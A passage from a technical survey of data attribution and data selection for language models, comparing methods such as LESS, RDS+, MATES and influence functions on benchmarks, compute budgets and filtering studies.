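For example, suppose a model has one parameter θ, which starts at 0, and the target loss is ½(θ − 3)², so the initial loss is 4.5. Example A and its copy A′ would each move θ by 2, and B would move it by 1. Ordinary influence predicts loss reductions of 6, 6 and 3, so choosing the two highest scores selects both copies. Together they move θ to 4, past the best value of 3, and the loss ends at 0.5. With the extra terms, A has the largest predicted reduction, 4, and is selected first. Adding A′ is then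 predicted to change the loss by −2 × 3 + 2 × 2 + ½ × 2² = 0, while adding B is predicted to change it by −3 + 2 + 0.5 = −0.5. The method therefore selects B, which moves θ to 3 and reduces the loss to zero.

The developer computes the vectors once, so each selection round needs only one dot product per remaining candidate. In tests on six combinations of small models and datasets, the estimates for groups of examples tracked the results of retraining much more closely than ordinary influence did.

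On small classifiers, selection by ordinary influence did worse than random selection. Its choices were concentrated in a few classes, much as Su and colleagues' top 1,000 were concentrated in one source. The interaction-aware selections were about as varied as random ones. The correction still describes the loss only near the current parameters, so it is least reliable when training on the chosen data would change those parameters a lot.

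## Whether attribution methods select better data than simpler methods

In the DsDm, LESS and MATES papers, each new method beat most of the simpler selectors it was compared with, but the papers used different models, data pools and tests. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compares a wider range of methods on the same three tasks: choosing training data, tracing facts to the examples a model learned them from, and finding unsafe examples in a tuning set. In each task, a method receives a model, a training set and a target set and scores every training example, so a formula that counts shared words can be compared directly with an influence function.

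### Choosing pretraining data

Jiao and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on FineWeb and saved checkpoints after 10,000 and 30,000 steps. At each checkpoint, they used each method to score a million passages of 2,048 tokens and select 100,000, then trained the model on the selected passages for 200 steps. The target set was LAMBADA, and the table gives average accuracy on seven other tests, including ARC. Representation similarity compares the model's internal states for a passage with its states for the target examples, and gradient similarity does the same with gradients. The classifier, which was used to build FineWeb-Edu, needs no target set.

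| Method | Accuracy, from step 10,000 | Accuracy, from step 30,000 | Compute (random = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.73 | 49.83 | 1 |
| BM25 (shared words) | 47.49 | 50.26 | 1 |
| Representation similarity | 47.54 | 50.23 | 4.3 |
| Gradient similarity | 47.56 | 50.26 | 11 |
| MATES | 47.76 | 50.13 | 1.13 |
| Educational-quality classifier | 47.73 | 50.63 | 1.07 |

All five methods beat random selection, by between 0.3 and 1 point. MATES was ahead of the classifier by 0.03 points at the earlier checkpoint and behind it by 0.5 at the later one. Gradient similarity took 11 times the compute of random selection and did about as well as BM25, which takes almost no compute. The margins are small partly because 200 steps make up only 2% of the model's training at the earlier checkpoint and less than 1% at the later one.

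Jiao and colleagues also ran a version of MATES that measured each passage's influence directly instead of predicting it with BERT. At the later checkpoint it scored 50.36, still below the classifier, so a better predictor of influence would probably not have beaten the classifier either. The target may be the problem, because a passage that immediately helps a model guess the last word of a story need not help it answer science questions. The classifier favours school-level explanations, which suit tests like ARC. The scores in the table therefore reflect the choice of goal as well as the method, and a target set closer to the seven tests might have helped the attribution methods.

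### How much the small margins mean

When Jiao and colleagues repeated a run with a different training seed, average accuracy changed by at most 0.1. If that corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.05, detecting a difference between MATES and the classifier at the earlier checkpoint would take more than 20 runs of each. The classifier's later lead of 0.37 over gradient similarity is much larger than the variation between seeds.

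But repeated training runs don't reduce the error from having a limited number of test questions. One of the seven tests, OpenBookQA, has 500 questions, and the classifier's model got eight more of them right than the gradient-similarity model. Those eight questions account for more than half of the lead in the seven-test average. On the other six tests, the lead averages 0.17 points.

The comparison is also biased in favour of every method over random selection. Each method used the partly random Gumbel selection from MATES, and the table reports its results at whichever of four temperatures did best on the final tests. At a badly chosen temperature, attribution methods could do worse than random selection. A developer would have to choose the temperature without seeing the test results, so the gains in practice are probably smaller.

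### Choosing instruction data

For instruction tuning, each method chose 10,000 examples from a pool of 200,000 to improve Llama 3.1 8B on one test at a time. The best method was RDS+, a form of representation similarity. It runs a model on an example, takes the internal state *hᵢ* at each of the *L* tokens, and averages them with more weight on later tokens:

$$e = \sum_{i=1}^{L} w_i h_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{i}{1+2+\dots+L}$$

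Later tokens get more weight because a language model processes text from left to right, so only their states can reflect most of it. A candidate's score is the cosine between its average *e* and the average *e* of a target example. The score does not estimate the effect of training on the candidate.

RDS+ scored higher than LESS on all three tests, with 62.4 against 60.0 on MMLU, 59.6 against 59.5 on GSM8K and 66.9 against 64.2 on BBH. Random selection scored 60.2, 59.6 and 65.6 on the same tests, averaged over three selections, so LESS was slightly worse than random selection on every test and RDS+ only matched it on GSM8K.

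The three random selections also give a rough estimate of the noise, with standard deviations of 0.5 to 0.75 points. The gaps of 2.4 and 2.7 points are probably real, and perhaps five runs of each method would be enough to check. Testing the 0.1-point gap on GSM8K would take about 200 runs of each method, which would hardly be worth the effort.

### Tracing false facts

Attribution did better when the task was to explain a model's behaviour. Earlier fact-tracing benchmarks tested whether methods could find training sentences that state a given fact, which usually contain the same words as the question. Jiao and colleagues made the task harder by planting false facts. They chose 20 answers and replaced each with a wrong one, such as "Italy" with "Canada", in half of the training examples that had it. After training, the model might say that Pietro Ferrero died in Canada, although no training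 example stated this. The task was to find the planted examples that caused the error.

For Pythia 1B, the top 50 examples by gradient similarity included 49% of the relevant ones, compared with 38% for representation similarity and 31% for BM25. For Llama 3.1 8B, both similarity methods reached about 63%, while BM25 stayed at 31%. The larger model's internal states may represent the relevant relationships better.

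However, the most relevant examples are not always the most influential. Jiao and colleagues removed the ten highest-scoring examples for each planted answer and retrained the model. With Llama 3.1 8B, false answers fell to 1% after removal by gradient similarity and to 20% after removal by representation similarity. The 1% result needs to be replicated, because LESS uses nearly the same formula and left 23%.

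An older benchmark, with the word overlap intact, shows the same mismatch more clearly. For Llama 3.1 8B, BM25 placed 87% of the supporting sentences in its top 50, and LESS placed 4%. The researchers then removed each method's top ten examples and retrained the model. It still answered correctly 39% of the time without BM25's examples and 29% without LESS's. LESS scored much lower on retrieval, but removing the examples it ranked highest reduced accuracy more.

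### Telling unsafe text from safe refusals

In the third task, Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations. They scored the rankings on a scale where 1 means every unsafe example ranks above every safe one, and a random ranking gets about 0.01. For Llama 3.2 1B, LESS scored 0.70 and representation similarity 0.76. They then added about 100 safe refusals, in which a user asks for something harmful and the model declines. LESS fell to 0.48 and representation similarity to 0.60. WildGuard, a language model trained to recognise unsafe content, fell only from 0.83 to 0.82.

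The gradient of a refusal may resemble that of an unsafe answer because the two share a subject and much of their wording. But training on a refusal should make unsafe answers less likely, so a method that estimates the effect of training should distinguish the two. Gradient scores failed to do this, which is their clearest failure in the benchmark, and they did no better with the larger Llama 3.1 8B, where LESS scored 0.37.

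LESS did better under retraining here too, though the numbers are erratic. In one setting, Llama 3.1 8B gave seriously unsafe answers 41% of the time after training on all the data, 32% after training without any of the 97 unsafe examples, and 23% after training without the 30 examples that LESS ranked highest. Removing 30 examples probably can't make a model safer than removing every unsafe one, so much of the difference must be noise.

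### Selecting from millions of examples

Most studies of instruction selection pick about 10,000 examples from a pool of 100,000 or 200,000, while developers often tune on hundreds of thousands. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, which introduced RDS+, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested nine approaches on a small pool and eight of them on a much larger one. When they selected 10,000 examples from 200,000 for Llama 2 7B, RDS+ averaged 46.4 over seven tests, compared with 44.2 for LESS and 42.2 for a random sample balanced across sources.

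The RDS+ average rose to 50.5 with a pool of 5.8 million examples. Several other methods got worse, including IFD, which fell from 38.7 to 35.8. The top 10,000 examples make up 5% of the small pool but less than 0.2% of the large one, so a flawed scoring method has many more chances to select odd examples. Ivison and colleagues did not run LESS on the large pool because of the compute needed to calculate gradients for all 5.8 million examples at three checkpoints, so their results don't show how accurately it selects data at that scale.

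They then selected larger sets for all seven tests at once. With the compute for scoring included, RDS+ outperformed random selection at equal total compute only when it selected about 326,000 examples or more, which is 6% of the pool. A model trained on 326,000 examples chosen by RDS+ scored 50.9, compared with 50.8 for one trained on the entire pool and 49.5 for one trained on Tülu 2, a hand-assembled mixture of the same size.

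Ivison and colleagues also computed RDS+ scores with eight models. It made little difference whether the selecting model was the one to be trained, or even came from the same family. This confirms that RDS+ doesn't measure much about any particular model. It evidently picks up properties of the text that help many models, so a small model can score the data for a large one.

RDS+ still needs a sensible target set. When Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests, replaced examples from the seven tests as the target, RDS+ scored 50.4 on the Tülu 2 pool, nearly as good as before. On the newer Tülu 3 pool, the same substitution gave 67.3, far below random selection at 74.7. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) reports that compressing the internal states beat RDS+ by 0.7 to 1.5 points when choosing 70,000 or 100,000 examples from 2 million.

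### Separating the scores from the selection rule

Published selection methods usually differ both in how they compare examples and in how they use those comparisons to choose a set. Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) tested these two parts separately in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, mostly with Llama 2 7B and the 200,000-example Tülu 2 pool.

They first ordered the pool by distance from the target set, using LESS gradients, RDS+ or an ordinary text-embedding model. They divided each ordering into tenths and trained a model on 500 examples from each tenth. With LESS gradients, training on closer data gave lower loss on the target set for all five tasks. With the other two representations, distance was only weakly related to loss, and on some tasks the farthest tenth gave the lowest loss.

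This is good evidence that gradient distance measures something real. But the loss was measured on the target examples themselves, where LESS is designed to reduce it, and GSM8K had only eight of these examples. Test accuracy also followed gradient distance on four of the five tasks, though less reliably with newer models. Yet on four of the five tasks, the tenth of the data closest by text embedding gave higher accuracy than the tenth closest by LESS, despite a much higher loss.

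They next compared selection rules, using LESS gradients for all of them. The original LESS rule ranks each candidate by its single best match to any target example, so the matches for one target example can fill the whole selection. The round-robin rule that Ivison and colleagues use goes through the target examples in turn and picks the closest remaining candidate for each. The original rule did worst on three of the five tasks. Round-robin tended to do best for small selections, while rules based on optimal transport, which spread the selection over the target set in a more calculated way, did better for larger ones.

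Nayak and colleagues show that all these rules approximately minimise a distance between the selected set *S* and the target set *Q*. Under assumptions that include a bounded, convex loss, they prove that the loss on the test *T* satisfies

$$L_T \le W(S,Q) + W(Q,T) + L_S + \text{other terms}$$

where *W* is the average distance that examples would have to move to turn one set into the other, and *L_S* is the training loss. Better selection can reduce *W*(*S*,*Q*), but it can't do anything about a target set that poorly represents the test.

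A second bound applies to the advantage of the closest possible set over a random one. Its main term shrinks in proportion to *B*^(−1/*d*), where *B* is the number of examples selected and *d* is the dimension of the representation. The compressed gradients have 8,192 dimensions, so going from 500 examples to 10,000 shrinks that term by about 0.04%. In the experiments, random selection caught up much faster than this as more examples were selected. The theory explains this only if the gradients vary along far fewer than 8,192 directions, as the researchers suggest they might.

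### Why the studies seem to disagree

Nayak and colleagues found that LESS gradients usually gave the best results at small budgets, whereas Ivison and colleagues found RDS+ clearly ahead. Both used Llama 2 7B, the Tülu 2 pool and round-robin selection, so the conflict is less about method than about which tests go into the average. The scores below are from Ivison and colleagues' 200,000-example pool:

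| Test | LESS | RDS+ | Best in Nayak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| TyDiQA | 57.5 | 52.3 | LESS |
| GSM8K | 21.5 | 20.9 | RDS+ |
| BBH | 41.8 | 42.7 | LESS |
| Codex (programming) | 19.6 | 31.8 | RDS+ or random |
| MMLU | 46.7 | 47.0 | LESS, on the harder MMLU-Pro |
| SQuAD | 84.7 | 88.2 | Not tested |
| AlpacaEval (chat) | 37.9 | 42.3 | Not tested |

In both studies, LESS does better than RDS+ on TyDiQA and worse on programming. The results differ on GSM8K and BBH, where the gaps in Ivison and colleagues' results are under a point and come from single runs. Nearly four-fifths of RDS+'s lead in their seven-test average comes from the programming test, which has 148 problems. Its next two largest leads are on SQuAD and AlpacaEval. Nayak and colleagues left out SQuAD because scores on it had levelled off, and AlpacaEval because it needs a paid judge.

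DATE-LM also used newer models and data. When Nayak and colleagues tested a newer pool called Dolci Instruct, RDS+ and text embeddings matched or beat LESS there too. Better pools may contain less bad data for gradient-based methods to filter out. DATE-LM also kept the highest-scoring examples instead of using round-robin selection, and took LESS gradients from one checkpoint, while Nayak and colleagues used four. Either choice could have worsened LESS's results. But Nayak and colleagues compared selection rules only on LESS gradients, so it isn't known whether keeping the highest scorers would hurt RDS+ just as much.

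Text length may explain some of the rest. At 10,000 examples, Nayak and colleagues found that LESS chose shorter texts than RDS+ on every task, and they suspect that longer texts helped RDS+ as the selections grew. Two selections with the same number of examples can contain very different amounts of text, and none of these comparisons held the number of tokens fixed.

### What gradient scores pick up besides the target

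*DeGMatch* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that most gradients of long worked solutions to mathematics problems point in similar directions. Just 50 directions accounted for 87% to 89% of the variation among candidate gradients, and these directions were much the same whatever the target.

Suppose each gradient has two entries. The first reflects the general style of worked solutions, and the second is positive for geometry and negative for algebra. A geometry target and a geometry candidate both have the gradient (10, 1), while an algebra candidate has (10, −1). The candidates' cosines with the target are 1 and 0.98, so they look almost equally good, and a little noise could reverse their order. Without the first entry, the cosines are 1 and −1.

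DeGMatch does this with real gradients. It uses text embeddings to narrow the pool to three times the number of examples needed, subtracts the average gradient, removes the leading shared directions, and then compares what is left with the target. The table gives average scores on eight mathematics tests for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model tuned on 10,000 solutions from a pool of 93,000:

| Selection | Average score | Training tokens (millions) |
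|---|---|---|
| Random | 55.0 | 60 |
| LESS | 57.0 | 71 |
| RDS+ | 58.2 | 85 |
| Longest solutions | 58.7 | 142 |
| DeGMatch | 60.7 | 87 |

Choosing the longest solutions beat both LESS and RDS+, though with far more tokens. RDS+ again chose longer texts than LESS, with about 20% more tokens, so its lead over LESS is hard to interpret. DeGMatch beat RDS+ with almost the same number of tokens, which is a fairer comparison. However, DeGMatch changes several things about LESS at once, and its first step is a text-similarity filter, so removing the shared directions may explain only part of its advantage.

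The wording of the target set is another confound. Gu, Pang and Shen (2026), in *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*, made five versions of each target set with the same content but small changes of wording or layout. They selected the top 5% of a pool for each version and measured overlap as the number of examples in both selections divided by the number in either. Overlap for LESS averaged 48% with Llama 2 7B and 40% with Qwen3 4B, and for TracIn it averaged 49% and 36%. The lowest overlap was 13%, for LESS on GSM8K with Qwen3, which means that two selections shared less than a quarter of their examples.

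Their method, CIGA, selects a single layer where gradients are large but change little when the wording changes. In both models this layer was always near the middle. CIGA then combines the ranking by that layer's gradients with a ranking by text similarity. The average overlap rose to 58% and 49%, and models tuned on the selected data beat those tuned on random data by 2.1 and 1.0 points.

Unstable selections can still be good. When Nayak and colleagues divided the closest tenth of their pool into ten smaller groups, models trained on different groups reached similar accuracy. If a pool contains many interchangeable examples, two selections can have little in common and work equally well. Instability is more damaging for attribution, because a developer who wants to know which examples caused a behaviour should not get a substantially different list after rephrasing the question.

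### Whether rank in attribution predicts rank in selection

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence that attribution methods select better data than simpler methods. In *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, they tested the same methods on both attribution and data selection. Their method, AirRep, starts from a small text-embedding model. They tuned a language model on each of 10,000 small training sets, recorded the resulting losses, and trained AirRep to predict which of two sets would give the lower loss on a given example. AirRep also weights the members of a set by relevance instead of simply adding up their scores.

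On FLAN, a collection of 66 language tasks, AirRep had a linear datamodeling score of 0.21. LoGra, an influence function that uses compressed gradients, scored 0.20, and LESS scored 0.16. Two measures of text similarity scored 0.03 and 0.01, and DSIR scored near zero. The methods ranked in roughly the same order when each chose 1,000 training examples per task. AirRep and the gradient methods did best, followed by the text measures, and only DSIR failed to beat random selection.

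This test is unusually favourable to attribution, though. The pool contains labelled examples of the tasks being tested, so a method can do well mostly by recognising the task. AirRep's top match came from the right task 86% of the time, compared with 51% for one text-embedding model. Sun and colleagues also used the test questions themselves as the target set. Even in this test, text measures that could barely predict the results of retraining selected better data than random selection did.

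Sun and colleagues measured a linear datamodeling score of 0.01 for a plain version of RDS on FLAN, compared with 0.16 for LESS. In Ivison and colleagues' selection experiments, a plain version of RDS that used only the final token averaged 45.4, ahead of LESS at 44.2. The two studies used different models and data, but a method that can barely predict the results of retraining can evidently select data about as well as one that predicts them better.

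DATE-LM allows a comparison within one study. These are its results for Llama 3.1 8B, with selection accuracy averaged over MMLU, GSM8K and BBH:

| Method | Planted examples found | False answers left after removal | Accuracy after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 62.6% | 1.0% | 60.6 |
| Representation similarity | 62.5% | 20.2% | 62.1 |
| LESS | 49.1% | 23.0% | 61.2 |
| BM25 | 31.3% | 27.3% | 60.7 |

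Both measures of fact tracing rank the four methods in the same order. Gradient similarity ranks first in fact tracing but last in selection, and the rank correlation between the two tasks is −0.2. Because there are only four methods and their selection scores are within 1.5 points of one another, this is not evidence of a negative relationship, but it doesn't support a strong positive one either.

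On this evidence, a method's rank in attribution is a poor predictor of its rank in selection. Attribution rank may help rule out methods that fail at both tasks, as DSIR did on FLAN, but it does not identify the best of the reasonable candidates. The tasks also differ because selection depends on the few examples at the very top of a ranking, how they work together, and whether lower loss on the target set brings higher test accuracy. A proper test would compare a dozen methods on both tasks with the same model, pool and target set, hold the number of training tokens fixed, and repeat every selection several times.

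## When data selection is worth its computing cost

Data selection is worthwhile only if it improves the model more than spending the same computing on further training would. This comparison does not apply to attribution, because longer training would not explain the model's behaviour. Attribution can therefore be worthwhile even if it takes more computing than the training run it explains.

### The break-even condition

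Luo and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which two developers each use 100 units of compute to train a model, one on random data and one on selected data. The selected data give the better model, but choosing them takes another 20 units. If each developer has only 100 units in total, the one who selects data has only 80 left for training.

Comparing selected and random data at equal training compute shows which data are better. To show whether selection was worthwhile, the comparison must also count the compute used for selection. Suppose a model scores 50 after 100 units of training on random data and 52 after 100 units on selected data, but selection uses 20 units. With a total budget of 100 units, only 80 remain for training on the selected data. If the last 20 units of training add 3 points, the model trained on selected data scores only 49, which is worse than using random data.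 If they add half a point, it scores 51.5 and selection is still worthwhile. Selection is easiest to justify when extra training has almost stopped helping.

Luo and colleagues also give a condition for saving computing. Let training on the whole pool cost 1, let α be the share of that training the developer still does after selection, and let ρ be the cost of selecting. The total is ρ + α, which is less than 1 when

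$$\rho < 1 - \alpha$$

Selection has to use less compute than it saves in training. If the developer trains on a fifth of the pool, a selector that uses 50% of the compute needed to train on the full pool brings the total to 70%, while one that uses 90% brings it to 110%. Any compute used to rescore the data later has to fit within the same saving.

This condition doesn't measure how good the model is, so a random fifth of the pool easily meets it but may give a worse model. The condition does test whether selection is worthwhile if α is instead the share of training that the selected data need to match the original run's score. In the 100-unit example, a selector that uses 20 units breaks even if its data match the random run after 80 units of training, which makes each unit on selected data worth 1.25 units on random data. D4 passed this test comfortably, as did MATES at 1 billion parameters.

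Whether data selection is worthwhile also depends on who does the computation and how often the results are reused. A developer who downloads quality scores that someone else computed needs compute only to apply them, and one who trains ten models on the same selection can divide the compute used for selection by ten.

### Cheap and expensive scores on one budget

In *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, Yin and Rush counted the compute used for selection and training towards a single limit. They selected from four public instruction datasets totalling 95.7 million tokens. They fine-tuned more than 600 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, each for one epoch on between 2.5% and 100% of this data. They tested the models on MMLU, BBH and IFEval, which tests instruction following.

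They compared random selection with BM25, similarity of text embeddings, perplexity and LESS. A 7-billion-parameter model computed the perplexities and gradients, whatever the size of the model they were tuning. The table sets their estimates of selection cost against one training pass over the whole pool, by the 6*ND* rule:

| Selector | Operations | Share of a pass, 7B | Share of a pass, 13B | Share of a pass, 70B |
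|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 10⁸ | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Embeddings | 4.4 × 10¹⁶ | 1% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Perplexity | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | 38% | 21% | 4% |
| LESS | 8.3 × 10¹⁸ | 206% | 111% | 21% |

For a 7-billion-parameter model, selecting data with LESS takes about twice as much computing as training on the whole pool, so it can't save computing on a single run of this kind, however good its choices are. If the developer keeps 5% of the pool, choosing the data takes about 40 times as much computing as training on it. The LESS figure is rough, because Yin and Rush inferred it partly from reported running times, but the conclusion would change only if the figure were far too high.

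With equal training compute, LESS was consistently the best selector, followed by perplexity. With equal total compute, including selection, BM25 and embeddings did best for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. Perplexity and LESS overtook them only at 70 billion parameters, and only for selections above about 5% of the pool.

Yin and Rush fitted curves of performance against total compute to the results from the two smaller models, then extrapolated to find when the compute-heavy scores become worthwhile. They estimate that perplexity is worth the compute when the model being trained is about 5 times the size of the model that scores the data, and gradients when it is about 10 times the size. The 70-billion-parameter runs agree with the estimate for gradients. The estimate for perplexity puts the threshold at about 35 billion parameters, but they trained no model near that size.

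These ratios would probably differ in other settings. Scoring compute grows with the size of the pool, while training compute grows with the number of examples selected, so a developer who picks the same number of examples from a much larger pool needs a higher ratio. Tuning for several epochs would lower the ratio, because each selected example then accounts for more training. Similarly, RDS+ was worth the compute it used only for large selections.

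A candidate's gradient doesn't depend on the target, so a developer can also compute it once and use it to choose data for many tasks. When Yin and Rush divided the compute for LESS selection among tasks, using the 7-billion-parameter model on MMLU, LESS matched the best low-compute methods at 10 tasks and passed them at 20, where each task's share was about a tenth of a training pass. With the 13-billion-parameter model, it needed about half as many tasks. LESS may therefore suit a company that tunes dozens of specialised models from one pool, but it isn't worth the compute for someone who tunes a single small one.

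### When the filtered data run out

Yin and Rush consider developers who have limited computing and more data than they can use. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) study the opposite case in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, where computing is plentiful and the pool of data is fixed. A strict filter then has a different drawback, because the developer must train repeatedly on the remaining text while the rejected text goes unused.

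They compared datasets by the lowest loss each could produce with any model size *M* and any number of training steps *N*:

$$\mathcal{L}^{*}(D) = \min_{M,N}\; \ell(D, M, N)$$

The researchers could not run this test on all 240 trillion tokens of their version of Common Crawl, so they drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens and filtered each one. This kept the relative sizes of the raw and filtered sets realistic. The models had between 15 million and 7 billion parameters. The main measure was average loss on three cleaner datasets: C4, FineWeb-Edu and the synthetic text collection Cosmopedia.

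They tested five filters on the smallest sample:

| Filter | Share of tokens kept | Tokens left from 670 million |
|---|---|---|
| At least two common English words | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Limits on repetition | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English only | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb (these three and similar rules) | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM-Baseline (RefinedWeb, deduplication and a quality classifier) | 2.1% | 14 million |

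With little compute, raw text was the worst choice. For the 15-million-parameter model, raw text showed no sign of overtaking the four looser filters, even after 100 billion tokens of training. But for models with at least 330 million parameters, raw text beat all five filters after enough passes over the data, and it did so sooner for larger models. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on the raw sample reached the lowest loss, 3.37.

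Data scarcity explains at least part of this. A 1-billion-parameter model can go through 14 million tokens very quickly, and it soon learns little from repeating them. Mohri and colleagues tested this explanation by giving DCLM-Baseline 100 million tokens, more than RefinedWeb had, and raw text still did better. Extreme scarcity therefore probably doesn't explain the whole result, though 100 million tokens is still very little for a model of that size.

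It also took more training for raw text to overtake RefinedWeb as the pool grew. With the 1-billion-parameter model, this happened after about one pass over the 670-million-token sample, three passes over a 2-billion-token sample and ten over a 10-billion-token sample. With an 80-million-parameter model, raw text overtook RefinedWeb on the smallest sample but not on the largest. With a bigger pool, it therefore takes both a bigger model and more training before filtering stops helping.

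### How much junk a model can absorb

Mohri and colleagues then made the data worse on purpose. In one test they added documents built from 10,000 invented words, each a string of three to eight random letters. In another they shuffled the words of new web pages and added up to eight times as much of this text as there was in the original sample.

Random strings and shuffled pages both hurt the 15-million-parameter model. Random strings did less and less damage as models grew, and shuffled pages eventually helped. At 330 million parameters, every mixture containing shuffled pages, except the one with eight times as much junk, gave a lower loss than the clean sample after about 11 billion training tokens. A shuffled page about France still contains "Paris" and "capital", so a model can learn which words occur together. These results show that a model short of text can use very poor text, but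 not that a model with plenty of ordinary text would benefit.

A simple linear model in the paper suggests why size matters. The model has to learn several patterns from inputs that never overlap, and it has room for only *r* of them. Its lowest possible error is

$$\sum_{j>r} \sigma_j^2 + \text{noise}$$

where σ*ⱼ* measures how much pattern *j* contributes to the predictions, with the largest first. If junk has σ = 3 and useful text has σ = 2, a model with room for one pattern learns the junk and has an error of 4 on the useful text. Removing the junk fixes that. A model with room for two patterns learns both, and the filter gains it nothing. This accounts for junk becoming harmless to large models, but not for shuffled pages making them better.

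False text could do more damage than gibberish, because a model can't easily distinguish it from true text. Mohri and colleagues looked for web pages related to questions in four MMLU subjects and used a language model to judge whether the pages supported or contradicted the right answer. Supporting pages outnumbered contradicting ones by more than ten to one in every subject. The researchers call this a very brief study, and the ratio might well be different for popular misconceptions.

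### The distance to 10³⁰ operations

Mohri and colleagues extrapolated from the crossing points to estimate how much training compute the whole 240-trillion-token crawl would need to beat its RefinedWeb version. They got about 10³⁰ operations whether they fixed training at 600 tokens per parameter or at four passes over the pool. They put current frontier pretraining near 5 × 10²⁶ operations and cite a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030. The larger Olmo 3 model took about 10²⁴.

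The two methods agree but describe very different training runs, which makes their agreement less reassuring. By the 6*ND* rule, four passes over the crawl with 10³⁰ operations imply a model with about 170 trillion parameters. With the same number of operations, training on 600 tokens per parameter implies a model with about 17 trillion parameters and more than 40 passes over the crawl. Both estimates also extrapolate from pools of at most 10 billion tokens to one 24,000 times larger.

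Raw text might do worse at full scale than in the experiments, because a small random sample contains few duplicates while the full crawl has many copies of the same pages. The experiments also left out synthetic data, which could add to the filtered text and raise the threshold. They mainly measured loss. Results on three easy benchmarks followed roughly the same pattern but were much noisier.

The comparison covers only using a filter and using none, but developers can also loosen the filter or repeat the best documents more often than the rest. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) studied how many times each document should appear. When they cut trillions of tokens down to billions, the best strategy was to take the highest-scoring documents without repeats, since there were enough of them. Repetition becomes useful when the training budget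 exceeds that supply. A mixture that repeats good pages and includes weaker ones once might beat both the raw crawl and the strict filter, at training budgets well below or above 10³⁰ operations.

### Filtering under ordinary budgets

At budgets developers have today, there is good evidence for filtering. Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2025), in *Curió-Edu 7B*, trained Llama 2 7B further on Portuguese text, and did the same with a 1.1-billion-parameter model. They compared a large web corpus with the 10 billion tokens in it that a classifier had rated as educational or scientific. The scores are averages over more than 40 Portuguese tasks:

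| Training data | 7B model | 1.1B model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion tokens of the full corpus | 34.6 | 14.4 |
| 20 billion random tokens from it | 32.9 | 13.0 |
| 10 billion educational tokens, seen twice | 37.6 | 13.7 |

The larger model scored higher when trained on the filtered text than on the full corpus, both at equal training cost and when the full-corpus model received five times as much training. (The paper's text gives the filtered model's score as 36.3 instead of 37.6, which would still be the best score.) Training on the full corpus cost about $7,000, and training on the filtered part cost about $1,400. These figures exclude the cost of the classifier, but a small one would hardly change the result. At the rate Penedo and colleagues reported for FineWeb-Edu, scoring this 120-billion-token corpus would take about 50 GPU-hours.

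Almeida and colleagues suggest that larger models make better use of good data. This seems to contradict Mohri and colleagues, whose larger models needed filtering less, but the experiments differed. Curió-Edu was trained on its filtered text for only two passes, so it did not run short of filtered data. Its "full" corpus had also been cleaned and deduplicated, so the comparison provides little evidence about raw web text. The apparent effect of size could also be noise, since there were only two model sizes and some of the smaller model's scores were below zero on a scale where zero is roughly chance.

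*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) covers more compute budgets, with over 500 models. Its method, BETR, picks web pages that resemble benchmark questions. According to its fitted curves, a model trained on the selected data needs only 21% of the compute to match the score of one trained on the unfiltered pool, so selection could use up to 79% of the original run's compute and still break even. BETR should use far less than that, because it scores most pages with a small text classifier.

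But BETR's advantage shrank with longer training. A 7-billion-parameter model scored about 62 with BETR and 56 without filtering after 140 billion tokens, and 66.5 against 63.3 after 1.4 trillion. The best share of the pool to keep also rose, from 3% at 10²⁰ operations to a projected 30% at 10²³. Nait Saada and colleagues found no clear trend of this kind in their experiments with quality classifiers once they allowed for noise, and they think extrapolation probably explains the difference. Bigger budgets probably favour looser filters, but that projection isn't a reliable basis for setting a threshold.

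### The same example for different models

Budget and model size can even reverse which examples are better. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, had two large models write answers to 12,000 mathematics problems. For each problem they chose either the answer that the model they were about to tune found most probable or the one it found least probable. They then tested the tuned models on ten sets of questions. The table shows how many of the ten each kind of answer won, with ties left out:

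| Model size | One epoch: probable answers | One epoch: improbable answers | Five epochs: probable answers | Five epochs: improbable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 10 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 3B | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 4B | 10 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| 7B | 8 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| 8B | 9 | 1 | 1 | 9 |

Probable answers are close to what the model would already write, so it learns from them quickly. Improbable answers contain more new information, but the smaller models mostly failed to learn it and often repeated themselves. For the 8-billion-parameter model, improbable answers were 4.0 points behind on average after one epoch and 1.5 points ahead after five.

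The lead after five epochs is less certain than it looks in the table. Dang and colleagues report the best of 20 checkpoints on each test, which inflates the scores for both kinds of answer, and some of the tests are small. The 7-billion-parameter model also had special training in mathematics, so the models differ in more than size. But the change between one epoch and five happened within the same model, so at least the effect of training time doesn't depend on comparing different models.

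A document's value to a selector therefore depends on both the model's size and the training budget. But a finished model's size, data and training time are already fixed, so a document's contribution to it is a single average effect for any stated counterfactual, though that effect may be hard to estimate.

*Computational Budget Should Be Considered in Data Selection* (2025) presents CADS, a method that takes the compute budget as an input and searches for which examples, and how many, give the best validation accuracy when training stops at that budget. A fixed scorer can respond to a bigger budget only by going further down the same ranking, while CADS can choose different examples. Luo and colleagues propose comparing the two at the same total budgets to test whether choosing different examples improves results beyond what changing the number of examples achieves.

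## Removing the data behind unwanted behaviour

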